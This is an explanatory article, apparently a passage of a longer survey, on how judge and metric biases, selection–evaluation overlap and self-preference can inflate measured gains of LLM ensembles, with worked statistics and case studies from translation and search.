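# Threats to validity when LLM ensembles are evaluated by judges and automated metrics

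## What is compared, who judges, and what validity means

An LLM ensemble produces one answer from several large language models, or from several samples of one model. Different models make different mistakes, so a good combination might do better than any of its members. This is easy to check when the task has an answer key. A legal summary or a poem has none, and human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers usually use another language model, the judge, to choose the better of two answers. Much of the evidence that ensembles beat single models consists of these verdicts, and its value depends on how the verdicts were produced and how they relate to quality.

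### Three ways to form one answer

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, compared the main kinds of ensemble on 42 tasks, from debugging code to writing a policy on organ allocation. They gave each task to Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, turned the same three answers into one by selection, by voting and by synthesis, and compared each result with a single baseline answer from Claude Opus alone.

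In selection, a judge reads the candidates and picks one. Maryanskyy and colleagues used a judge panel, combining the verdicts of Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3p2. A selected answer can never be better than the best candidate, as *LLM-Blender* (2023), the paper on an early ensemble system, noted. The share of the available gain that a judge captures is the average quality of its picks minus the average quality of all candidates, divided by the gain that a perfect selector would have made. If candidates average 6 points out of 10, the best candidate averages 8 and the judge's picks average 7, the judge has captured half of the available gain.

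Real judges can capture well under half of the gain. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge chose among four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and captured 21% of the gain. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which looked respectable, but much of it came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the scores were so coarse that 67% of pairs were tied.

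Voting needs no outside judge, and the rule is simple when answers are short. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) describes a three-model classifier that picks any label two models agree on or, if all three differ, the label with the highest average probability. A vote can change the outcome only where members disagree, and two of those models disagreed on 14.2% of test examples. Long answers almost never match word for word, so Maryanskyy and colleagues had each of their three models vote for the candidate it rated best, and broke ties at random. Voting on long answers therefore means having the models that wrote them act as judges.

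Synthesis produces a new text, which can be better than the best candidate or worse than the worst. In the experiment by Maryanskyy and colleagues, Claude Sonnet read all three candidates and blended them into a single response. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, use two models. An analyst model sorts the candidates' claims, conflicts and sources into a structured note, and a writer model composes the answer from the note without seeing the candidates.

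*Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), also counts as ensembles some systems that never combine finished answers. Routers choose a model before any answer is generated, and cascades query models one after another until an answer passes some test. Evaluating these systems raises different problems, mostly about cost.

### From a prompt to a verdict

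Evaluators usually compare an ensemble with its baseline by pairwise judging, in which a judge reads a prompt and two answers and either picks the better answer or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two early models. The models were asked what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds and then, in a follow-up, for three ways this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B gave a short list that repeated the same point about the money supply. Vicuna-13B wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. The judge, GPT-4, saw both conversations under the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". It preferred Vicuna's answer and briefly explained its choice, describing the answer as "relevant and accurate".

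Most readers would prefer it too. But buying bonds raises their prices and lowers interest rates, and Vicuna's paragraph on interest rates wrongly describes the Federal Reserve's purchases as making mortgages and car loans more expensive. The verdict may be right about which answer is better even though the stated reason is wrong.

Judges can also show position bias, where the verdict depends on which answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders, counted a win only when the same answer won both times, and treated every other result as a tie. Maryanskyy and colleagues instead randomised the order of the candidates, which takes fewer judge calls and evens out the bias over many comparisons.

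Some studies use pointwise judging, in which the judge scores one answer at a time. Wu and colleagues had a judge mark each answer from 0 to 4 on a list of weighted criteria, some of them penalties, and converted the total to a percentage. For example, full marks on a criterion of weight 10 and half marks on one of weight 5 earn 50 points out of a possible 60. A penalty of weight 10 marked at 3 then subtracts 30 points, leaving 20 out of 60, or 33.3%. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that an answer with a higher pointwise score than another may still lose a direct comparison with it. A judge's pairwise verdicts may also be circular, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

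Model judges came into wide use in 2023. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, for this kind of judging. In Chatbot Arena, from the same group, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. AlpacaEval, also from 2023, has a judge compare every system's answers with those of one fixed reference model. Ensemble builders soon adopted these tests. The paper that introduced Mixture-of-Agents, a layered synthesis ensemble, supported mixing models partly with results from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

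By the end of 2025, using models as judges was common. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-processing conferences. Under 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a model judge. In 2025, 46% did, slightly more than used human evaluation. Industry looks similar. In a late-2025 survey by the software company LangChain for its *State of Agent Engineering*, 53.3% of organisations that evaluate their AI agents used model judges and 59.8% used human review. Human voting has also grown, and Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) reported more than five million votes in February 2026.

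### Win rate and the Bradley–Terry model

The simplest summary of many verdicts is the win rate, which is the share of comparisons that a system wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. Six wins, two ties and two losses give a win rate of (6 + 1)/10 = 0.7, where 0.5 is parity.

A win rate describes one pair of systems. To place several on a common scale, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a single strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

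P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Only the difference counts. Equal strengths give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

Suppose an ensemble, a baseline and a third system are compared ten times per pair. The ensemble beats the baseline 7–3 and the third system 7–3, and the baseline beats the third system 6–4. No set of strengths reproduces all three scores exactly. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, finds the strengths at which each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number, here 14, 9 and 7. With the baseline fixed at 0, the ensemble's strength is 0.71 and the third system's is −0.28. The fitted chance that the ensemble beats the third system is 0.73, a little above the observed 0.70, because the third system's losses to the baseline also count against it. The model is attractive because it uses results from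 each pair to inform its estimates for the others. It also assumes that one number per system is enough, which fails when preferences form cycles.

Maryanskyy and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model to correct for individual judges' biases before reporting win rates. Each figure below is a win rate against the single Claude Opus answer. The last row shows a fourth ensemble from their experiment, in which the panel selected among three Claude Opus samples.

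| Ensemble | Claude Sonnet | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3p2 | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, panel selects | 0.958 | 0.756 | 0.595 | 0.810 |
| Three models, members vote | 0.492 | 0.496 | 0.512 | 0.496 |
| Three models, Sonnet synthesises | 0.234 | 0.131 | 0.345 | 0.179 |
| Three Opus samples, panel selects | 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.619 | 0.512 |

The plain average of the three judges in the top row is 0.770, so the correction alone added four points to the headline result.

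### Agreement between judges

Two statistics commonly describe how much the judges in the table differ. Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters agree on individual verdicts, corrected for chance. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). For example, two judges might both prefer the ensemble in seven of ten comparisons, both prefer the baseline in one, and disagree on the other two, with each judge preferring the ensemble in one of them. They agree 80% of the time. But each judge prefers the ensemble in eight of the ten comparisons, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38.

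The gap between 80% and 0.38 is typical. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges over about 541,000 judgments and concludes that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to discriminate by tens of percentage points.

For the selection ensemble in the top row of the table, Maryanskyy and colleagues report an average kappa of only 0.095 between pairs of judges, which they attribute to genuine disagreement about how to rank stylistically different answers. Kappa is also limited by how often each judge prefers the ensemble. Leaving ties aside, two judges that prefer it 96% and 60% of the time, roughly as Sonnet and DeepSeek did, cannot reach a kappa above 0.12, however closely their verdicts match. Judges can therefore have a low kappa even if they agree about which tasks the ensemble handled best and differ only in how readily they prefer it.

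Kendall's tau compares whole rankings. It subtracts the number of pairs of systems that are in opposite orders in the two rankings from the number that are in the same order, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. The four ensembles in the table make six pairs. Five are in the same order under Sonnet's and DeepSeek's win rates and one is in the opposite order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

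Sonnet and DeepSeek disagree on the order of only one pair, the mixed team and the three Opus samples, both with panel selection. Sonnet puts the mixed team far ahead, while DeepSeek puts it slightly behind. Maryanskyy and colleagues base their conclusion that diversity helps on this comparison, but tau weights all pairs equally and ignores the size of the gap. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) discusses both limitations.

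### What the claim requires

"This ensemble gives better answers than the baseline" contains several claims, which social scientists have long had terms to distinguish. Writing about experiments in education in 1963, Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley distinguished internal validity (whether the treatment made the difference in the experiment at hand) from external validity (how far the result extends to other people, settings and measurements). The 2002 textbook by William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Campbell also covers construct validity and statistical conclusion validity.

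The word "gives" makes the claim causal, so the claim needs internal validity. The measured difference must come from the ensemble and not from something else that differed between the two sides, such as the length of the answers or the judge's own part in producing them. For example, over 100 tasks, Wu and colleagues' two-step synthesis scored 1.87 points above a version that merged the candidates in a single call. In an exploratory check on the 68 tasks where the returned model labels matched, it scored 1.69 points below, so it must have led by about 9.4 points on the other 32. The overall lead may have arisen because the providers served different models to the two versions, though the 32 tasks may also have differed in other ways. Wu and colleagues say that isolating the effect of the analyst step would take a controlled study.

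The sentence specifies no judge, prompt or date, so it is a claim of external validity, meaning that the conclusion should hold for other judges, prompts, models and times. Maryanskyy and colleagues ran everything within 72 hours, on six tasks in each of seven categories, and they claim to have shown only that the effect exists, not how large it would be on other tasks. This caution is sensible, because their synthesis ensemble lost to a single Claude Opus answer about four times in five, while the one built by Wu and colleagues, which used newer models and was scored by a different judge, did about as well as Claude Opus 5.

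To support a claim of "better answers", a score needs construct validity, meaning that it measures the quality the claim names. Thomas and colleagues break this into a few questions, including whether the thing measured is real and whether it is what people care about. The answer can depend on the wording of the claim. GPT-4's verdict on the bond question is probably a fine measure of which reply a reader would like more, but it failed as a measure of accuracy because GPT-4 accepted a reply that reversed cause and effect.

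Statistical conclusion validity comes first. It concerns whether the data show a difference at all, and with what precision. Maryanskyy and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.768 to 0.851 for the selection ensemble, which is well above parity. The interval for the voting ensemble, 0.425 to 0.563, includes parity, so the data do not show a difference from the baseline. The result also depends on the choice of baseline. Wu and colleagues' ensemble beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 6.18 points, but its lead over Claude Opus 5 was 0.47, with an interval from −0.69 to 1.61, so an advantage over that model is unproven.

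Reliability and validity often appear together, but they are different properties. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, whether or not that result is right. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, attribute unreliability to random error and invalidity to systematic error. Making more comparisons averages out random error but does not reduce systematic error. *Reliability without Validity* reports two judges in commercial use whose verdicts were more than 95% stable on repetition but had severe position bias, meaning that the judges consistently favoured a position in the prompt.

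### Two meanings of "judge selection bias"

The phrase "judge selection bias" covers two distortions that call for different remedies. One comes from the researcher's choice of judge. If Maryanskyy and colleagues had used Claude Sonnet alone, the top row of their table would have read 0.958, close to a win in every comparison. With DeepSeek-V3p2 alone, it would have read 0.595. Neither figure is a mistake, but they give very different impressions of the ensemble. This distortion chiefly threatens external validity, and researchers can detect it by trying other judges.

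The other distortion, selection–evaluation overlap, arises when a judge picks the answers that it later scores. Suppose a judge favors section headings, regardless of whether they improve an answer. It will tend to pick the candidate with headings and then rate it above a baseline answer without them. This raises the ensemble's win rate even though its answers are no better, which threatens internal validity. Adding more judges does not help if they also do both jobs. The remedy is to score the answers with judges that had no part in choosing them.

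Relying on one judge can distort a study's results, and so can using judges that help produce the answers they score. A study can avoid one of these problems and still have the other. Wu and colleagues kept their main judge, DeepSeek Flash, out of every step that produced an answer, but it made 600 of their 720 judgments. Maryanskyy and colleagues used three judges from three companies, but for their selection ensembles the same three picked the winning answer and then scored it against the baseline.

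## When the same judge selects an answer and scores it

Under selection–evaluation overlap, a judge's preferences help the winning answer twice, once when the judge selects it and again when the judge scores it. A short calculation shows how much this can add to an ensemble's apparent gain.

### The size of the inflation

Suppose each candidate answer has a quality q, and the judge's taste adds a bonus or penalty b, for a total score of q + b. The judge would give the same answer the same b if it scored that answer again. Across candidates, q and b are independent and normally distributed, with means of zero and variances Vq and Vb. The baseline is one more answer from the same pool, so its expected quality and expected score are both zero.

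The scores have variance Vq + Vb. The highest of n scores lies on average k standard deviations above the mean, where k is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. It is 0.846 for three candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. According to the judge, then,

measured gain = k·√(Vq + Vb).

A high score comes partly from quality and partly from taste, in proportion to their variances. An answer with score S has an expected quality of S·Vq/(Vq + Vb), and for the winning answer this means

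true gain = k·Vq/√(Vq + Vb).

With three candidates and Vq = Vb = 1, the measured gain is 1.20 and the true gain is 0.60. The measured gain is 1 + Vb/Vq times the true gain, however many candidates there are, but the difference between them grows with the number of candidates because k does.

A perfect selector would gain k·√Vq. The judge captures a share √(Vq/(Vq + Vb)) of that gain, which equals the correlation between its scores and quality among answers to the same prompt. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 captures half of the available gain, but the gain measured by its own scores is four times the actual gain. The judge tested by Landesberg fits this reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.27 and a share of 21%. Its many ties probably explain some of the shortfall. Every judge captures 100% of the gain by its own scores, because it picks the candidate it scores highest, so measuring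 how well a judge selects requires scores from another source.

Overlap also affects win rates. If three candidates and a baseline come from the same pool, a judge with consistent preferences that never declares a tie is equally likely to prefer any of the four answers. The candidate it selects therefore beats the baseline three times in four. With n candidates, the figure is n/(n + 1). This is true even if the judge's preferences have nothing to do with quality, so overlap alone can give a three-candidate ensemble a win rate of 0.75.

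Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the inflation on programming problems, where hidden tests establish whether a program works. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judged them without running them. For a single program, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true rate. For the program the judge selected from the 16, the gap was 58.8 points. Selection raised the true pass rate only from 27% to 29%, so nearly all of the apparent improvement was inflation. The judge may have been more lenient because it was assessing its own programs, but the gap was still 37.8 points when a larger model from the same family did the selecting and scoring.

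### Asking again, and asking another judge

Verdicts also contain noise, which differs each time a judge reads an answer. Selecting answers by noisy scores produces the winner's curse, named after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula very like the one above, with noise in place of taste. They trace it to the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. In their experiments, Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. These tasks had answer keys,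 so the error came from which questions happened to be in the set, and a larger set reduced it. A larger set would not reduce the error from a judge's taste, because that taste is the same on every question.

The table adds noise with variance Ve to the scores in the earlier example, so each score is q + b + noise. There are three candidates. The variances of q, b and the noise are each 1, and V is the sum of these variances. The true gain is 0.49.

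| Who scores the winning answer | Measured gain | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The selecting judge, reusing its original scores | k·√V | 1.47 |
| The selecting judge, asked again | k·(Vq + Vb)/√V | 0.98 |
| A second judge whose taste has a correlation of 0.5 with the first | k·(Vq + 0.5·Vb)/√V | 0.73 |
| A judge with unrelated taste | k·Vq/√V | 0.49 |

Rescoring the selected answer with the same judge removes only the inflation that came from noise. The measured gain is still twice the true one, and rescoring a hundred more times wouldn't change that. A second judge helps to the extent that its biases differ from the first judge's. If both overrate answers with headings, the second will agree with the first one's choice partly because of that shared bias.

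A panel of judges that both selects and scores the answers can reduce the inflation but not remove it. If there is no noise and quality and taste have equal variance, one judge measures twice the true gain. Three judges measure 1.33 times the true gain if their tastes are uncorrelated, and 1.67 times if each pair of tastes has a correlation of 0.5.

### The selection bottleneck experiment

In the experiment by Maryanskyy and colleagues, the same panel of three judges selected the answers and scored them. The experiment was meant to explain why two earlier papers disagreed. The Mixture-of-Agents paper had found that teams of different models beat single models, while a later paper on "Self-MoA" found that several samples of one strong model did better than a mixed team. Both combined answers by synthesis. Maryanskyy and colleagues proposed that diversity helps only if the method of combining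 answers is good enough at finding the best one.

Their model starts from the share of the available gain that a selector captures, which they call s. If a team's candidates have average quality M and its best candidate has average quality O, the selected answer has expected quality

s·O + (1 − s)·M.

They assume that samples from one model are so alike that selecting among them gains nothing, so a team of identical models stays at that model's average, μ. A diverse team does better when s exceeds the threshold

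s* = (μ − M)/(O − M).

For example, if a team's candidates average 6 points, its best candidate averages 8 and the strongest single model averages 7, the threshold is 0.5. A pilot study on eight tasks estimated the threshold at about 0.57, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.65.

The main experiment ran five ensembles on all 42 tasks, for a total of 210 runs. Four of the ensembles appeared in the earlier table of win rates. In the fifth, the much weaker Claude Haiku replaced GPT-5.4, and the panel again selected the answer. The three comparisons planned in advance all involved the ensemble in which the panel selected among Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its win rate was 0.298 higher than that of three Opus samples, 0.313 higher than that of the same team with voting, and 0.631 higher than with synthesis.

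Maryanskyy and colleagues conclude that panel selection is well above the threshold, voting is near it, and synthesis is below it. But the evidence for the panel's skill is a win rate of 0.810 that the panel itself awarded, and any judge appears to select perfectly when measured by its own scores. Whether a given judge reaches a threshold like 0.57 remains an open question. Landesberg's judge fell well short of it when scoring answers one at a time, but captured 61% of the gain when comparing two candidates.

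### What independent judges found

Maryanskyy and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and give several reasons to think it did little harm. One is that the panel also scored the voting and synthesis ensembles, for which it had selected no answers, and ranked the ensembles consistently. This is weak evidence because overlap would also place the selection ensembles above the others.

The ensemble of three Opus samples is a poor test of whether the panel favours its own choices when candidates differ. It went through the same selection and scoring and won only 0.512 of the time, but a judge's taste can only affect a choice between answers the judge can tell apart. When independent judges later compared this ensemble with the baseline, all 756 verdicts were ties. DeepSeek, the only original judge that often expressed a preference here, gave the selected samples a win rate of 0.619. Using the same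 judge to select and score would produce such a result, but it could have other causes.

The ties are puzzling because the tasks included a cycle of poems and a piece of epistolary fiction, on which separate samples would normally differ. The paper describes the baseline once as a single Opus call and elsewhere as an "Opus-only homogeneous run". If the baseline answer came from the same run as the three samples, the judge may sometimes have compared an answer with itself.

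The best reply is a second round of scoring by GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-5, none of which had selected any answers. GPT-4o-mini declared a tie in 99.6% of 1,260 comparisons, so the main results use only the other two models' scores.

| Ensemble | Did the original judges select the answer? | Original win rate | Independent win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini and Haiku, panel selects | Yes | 0.929 | 0.726 |
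| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, panel selects | Yes | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three Opus samples, panel selects | Yes | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, members vote | No | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, Sonnet synthesises | No | 0.179 | 0.312 |

All three planned comparisons kept their direction, but the differences shrank. The advantage over three Opus samples fell from 0.298 to 0.111, the advantage over voting from 0.313 to 0.105, and the advantage over synthesis from 0.631 to 0.299. These are the declines of "53–67%" that the paper attributes to win rates. The main ensemble's win rate fell by about a quarter. The original 95% interval for the first difference, 0.250 to 0.345, was far above the new estimate of 0.111. Such intervals account for chance variation between tasks but not for a bias that affects every task.

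### How much of the fall was due to overlap?

Maryanskyy and colleagues describe the smaller differences as consistent with partial circularity in the original scores. That is plausible, but the new judges also scored many comparisons as ties (76.7% for Gemini Flash and 50.3% for GLM-5, an average of 63.5%). A tie counts as half a win, so frequent ties pull every win rate towards 0.5.

Suppose the independent judges tied in 63.5% of comparisons and preferred the main ensemble in 81% of the rest, as the original panel did. Counting each tie as half a win, the win rate would be 0.635 × 0.5 + 0.365 × 0.81 = 0.613, almost exactly the observed 0.611. Ties could therefore explain the whole fall without any effect from judge overlap. This calculation somewhat overstates the effect of ties, because the ensemble of three Opus samples produced only ties. Without that ensemble, the average tie rate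 is about 54%, and the same calculation gives 0.64. The original judges also declared some ties, which would reduce the effect further.

The synthesis ensemble offers another check, because no judge selected its answers. Its win rate still moved from 0.179 to 0.312, or 41% of the way to parity. If the main ensemble had moved by the same proportion, its win rate would have fallen from 0.810 to 0.68. It actually fell to 0.611, so overlap could explain about 0.07 of the total fall of 0.20. For the ensemble with Haiku, overlap could explain only about 0.03.

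These figures are rough because the change of judges did not affect all ensembles in the same way. The ensemble with Haiku beat the main one by 0.119 under the original judges and by 0.115 under the independent ones, whereas a uniform pull towards 0.5 would have shrunk the difference noticeably. A tie can also be the correct judgement, because if the selected answers were better mainly to the panel's taste, judges with other tastes would be right to see little difference. The evidence is consistent with an overlap bias anywhere from small to large.

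Other features of the experiment add to the uncertainty. The original judges disagreed widely about the main ensemble, with an average kappa of only 0.095. Maryanskyy and colleagues point out that DeepSeek, unrelated to any of the competing models, shows the same pattern as the other judges, but DeepSeek was the judge that put the main ensemble slightly behind three Opus samples. Claude Sonnet also judged the syntheses it had written, but they reply convincingly that these did very badly and that Sonnet's win rate for them (0.234) was almost the same as the other two judges' average (0.238).

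No human rated any of the answers, so we cannot tell whether 0.810 or 0.611 is closer to the truth. The poor result for this form of synthesis is the most secure finding, because both sets of judges put it well below the baseline. The size of the benefit from diversity is less certain, and that benefit depends on a comparison with an ensemble whose constant ties are hard to explain.

### Search and translation, where people checked

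Studies of search engines have the human labels that this experiment lacked. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) took the 60 best entries in a 2024 search competition and reordered each entry's results with UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. Reordering improved the results when they were scored with human labels, so UMBRELA was a useful selector. But when UMBRELA was also used for scoring, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1. The same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

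The ranking of systems also became less reliable. Kendall's tau between UMBRELA's ranking and the human one fell from 0.84 before the reordering to 0.63 after it. Among the top 20 systems, tau after the reordering was 0.44, so the two rankings ordered about 28% of those pairs differently. Differences among the top systems matter most when researchers claim a new best result.

Dietz and colleagues used the same stored grades for selection and scoring, as in the first row of the table of measured gains, so their simulation includes inflation from noise as well as taste. A system that made its own calls to UMBRELA might gain a little less. But the problem had already appeared in practice, when one of the original entries, which had a language-model evaluator built in, scored 0.81 with UMBRELA and 0.63 with human labels.

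Machine translation has a longer history of selecting outputs with automatic metrics. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a system samples many translations and keeps the one that a metric rates as closest, on average, to all the others. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) sampled 128 translations of each passage from Gemini 1.0 Pro. Greedy decoding, which produces one translation by always taking the most likely next piece of text, averaged 1.58 on the metric MetricX, where lower scores are better. Using MetricX to select from the samples cut the average to 0.66.

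Human raters then marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. By their ratings, selecting with a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding, and in four cases it was significantly worse. In one Chinese passage, a seller says that an item has not been shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. Selecting with MetricX produced a smooth English version with the words "don't have it in stock yet", which a rater marked as a serious mistranslation.

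Scoring with a different metric often did not reveal the problem. Raters rated translations chosen with a related metric, MetricX-QE, worse than greedy ones, but six other learned metrics scored the MetricX-QE choices higher. Metrics that count matching words or characters scored them lower. The learned metrics probably share tastes because their designs and training data are similar. They resemble the second judge in the table, whose taste has a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's.

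Earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection used to help mainly by improving fluency, and that current models are already fluent. In the formula, Vq has shrunk while Vb has not, so more of the choices depend on taste. The same could happen in any ensemble whose members are all good at the task.

As with metrics, selecting answers with a language-model judge can raise that judge's score even when another score falls. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used a judge called Prometheus 2 to select among 20 Chinese-to-English translations. The average Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the score from COMET, a standard translation metric, fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

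### Remedies

A judge used only for scoring should preferably come from a different model family than the selector, because it is then less likely to share the selector's preferences. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which presents an automated method for evaluating reports, found that using a different model family, combined with explicit grounding in source documents, protected its scores against circularity. A study with only three judges can rotate them, so that each scores the answers the other two would have selected.

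Independent judges must also be able to tell answers apart. Researchers can check this before the main comparison by giving the judges pairs of answers with a known difference in quality and counting the ties. If Maryanskyy and colleagues had done this, they could have replaced GPT-4o-mini and estimated how far ties from the other two judges would pull win rates towards 0.5.

Better selection also helps, but it does not remove the need for separate scoring. Kovacs and colleagues selected translations by their average rank on several metrics, and human raters found the translations chosen by the best combination of metrics significantly better than those from greedy decoding. For questions with a definite answer, Zhou had the judge write its own solution before assessing a candidate. This cut the larger judge's gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points but slightly increased the gap for the small judge,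 whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

The strongest check is to have people score answers that people had no part in selecting. The organisers of the 2025 WMT translation competition relied on human scoring of this kind for their official results. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) presents their automatic ranking and warns that its scores might favour systems that select their outputs with metrics. The organisers combined several metrics and two language-model judges to limit this bias, but some entrants had used the judging method itself to train their systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports the final evaluation, in which professional annotators marked errors in the translations. The organisers could afford human ratings for only about 18 systems per language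 pair and used the automatic scores to choose them, so even the human evaluation was not entirely independent of those scores.

Human scoring need not be expensive for an experiment the size of the one by Maryanskyy and colleagues. One human comparison for each of the 42 tasks would give a win rate with a standard error of about 0.07, which is precise enough to distinguish 0.81 from 0.61. Confirming a modest lead over the baseline would take more comparisons, around 160 for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true win rate is 0.61.

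When new ratings can't be collected, a statistical correction may help. Pombal and colleagues trained a model to predict one metric's score from the scores of other metrics, using translations that metric had not influenced. For systems that did use the metric for selection, the predicted score replaces the inflated one. On data from the 2024 WMT competition, this method ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. The correction depends on the other metrics, so it can't remove a bias they all share.

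Studies should also publish the selecting judges' estimate beside the independent one, with the tie rate for each judge and each ensemble. Hu and Tang recommend a similar practice for systems that improve themselves. In their experiments, scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Maryanskyy and colleagues published both sets of win rates, but they gave only each judge's tie rate across all ensembles. Tie rates for each ensemble, from both sets of judges, would show how much of the fall from 0.810 to 0.611 came from ties.

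## Judges that favour their own or related models

A judge that had no part in choosing an ensemble's answers may still be related to the models that wrote them. A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own answers more than their quality warrants, and family preference when it does the same for answers by other models in its family. For example, Claude Sonnet might favour answers by Claude Opus, a larger model from the same developer, because of their writing style.

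Measuring self-preference requires separating bias from real differences in quality. A strong model should prefer its own answers to a weak model's most of the time, so a high rate of choosing itself is not evidence of bias. A weak model can overrate its own answers and still rank them near the bottom. Researchers therefore need to compare the judge's verdicts with a reference, such as an answer key, human ratings or other judges' verdicts on the same answers. Their different choices of reference account for much of the disagreement about how large self-preference is.

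### How a relative's answers shift the win rate

A judge can distort the result for an ensemble without ever seeing its own work. Suppose family preference adds λ to the chance that a relative's answer beats an unrelated one, and has no effect when both answers or neither come from the judge's family. If the judge's family wrote a share E of the ensemble's final answers and a share B of the baseline's, the ensemble's win rate shifts by

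λ·(E − B).

With λ = 0.05, an ensemble that takes half of its answers from a relative of the judge gains 2.5 percentage points against an unrelated baseline. If the baseline's answers all come from a relative of the judge, the same ensemble loses 2.5 points. In synthesis, one model usually writes every final answer, so E is 1 if that model is related to the judge, even if all the candidate answers came from other families.

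In the experiment by Maryanskyy and colleagues, Claude Opus was always the baseline but only one of the main ensemble's three members, so family preference should have lowered the ensemble's win rate when Claude Sonnet was the judge. Instead, the ensemble's win rate was highest with Sonnet and lowest with DeepSeek, which had no model from its own family in the ensemble or as the baseline. Any family preference was therefore outweighed by other differences between the two judges.

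### Separating preference from candidate strength

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference in four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pair of candidate families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. When a judge picked different answers in the two orders, each answer received half a point.

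Let P(j, c) be the average support that judge j gives to candidate family c, with 0.5 as parity. Awuni and colleagues split it into four parts:

P(j, c) = μ + a(j) + b(c) + γ(j, c).

In this equation, μ is the overall mean, a(j) is the judge effect, b(c) is the candidate's general strength, and γ(j, c) is the interaction, or the support this judge gives this candidate beyond what the other terms predict. Each comparison distributes exactly one point, so every judge's average is 0.5 and the judge effect is zero. Family preference appears in γ(f, f), where the judge and the candidate both come from family f.

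The obvious way to look for it is along a judge's row, comparing the judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. The candidate effects add up to zero, so the other three average −b(f)/3, and the same holds for the interactions in that row. This gives

row estimate = (4/3)·(b(f) + γ(f, f)).

The estimate includes the family's strength, so a judge from a strong family looks biased even if it isn't. The alternative is to go down a column, comparing the support that one candidate family receives from its own judge with the support it receives from the other three judges. The candidate's strength is then the same on both sides and cancels:

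column estimate = (4/3)·γ(f, f).

The table lists the families from strongest to weakest. The row estimates for Llama and Gemma follow from the published support values.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Row estimate | Column estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
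| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

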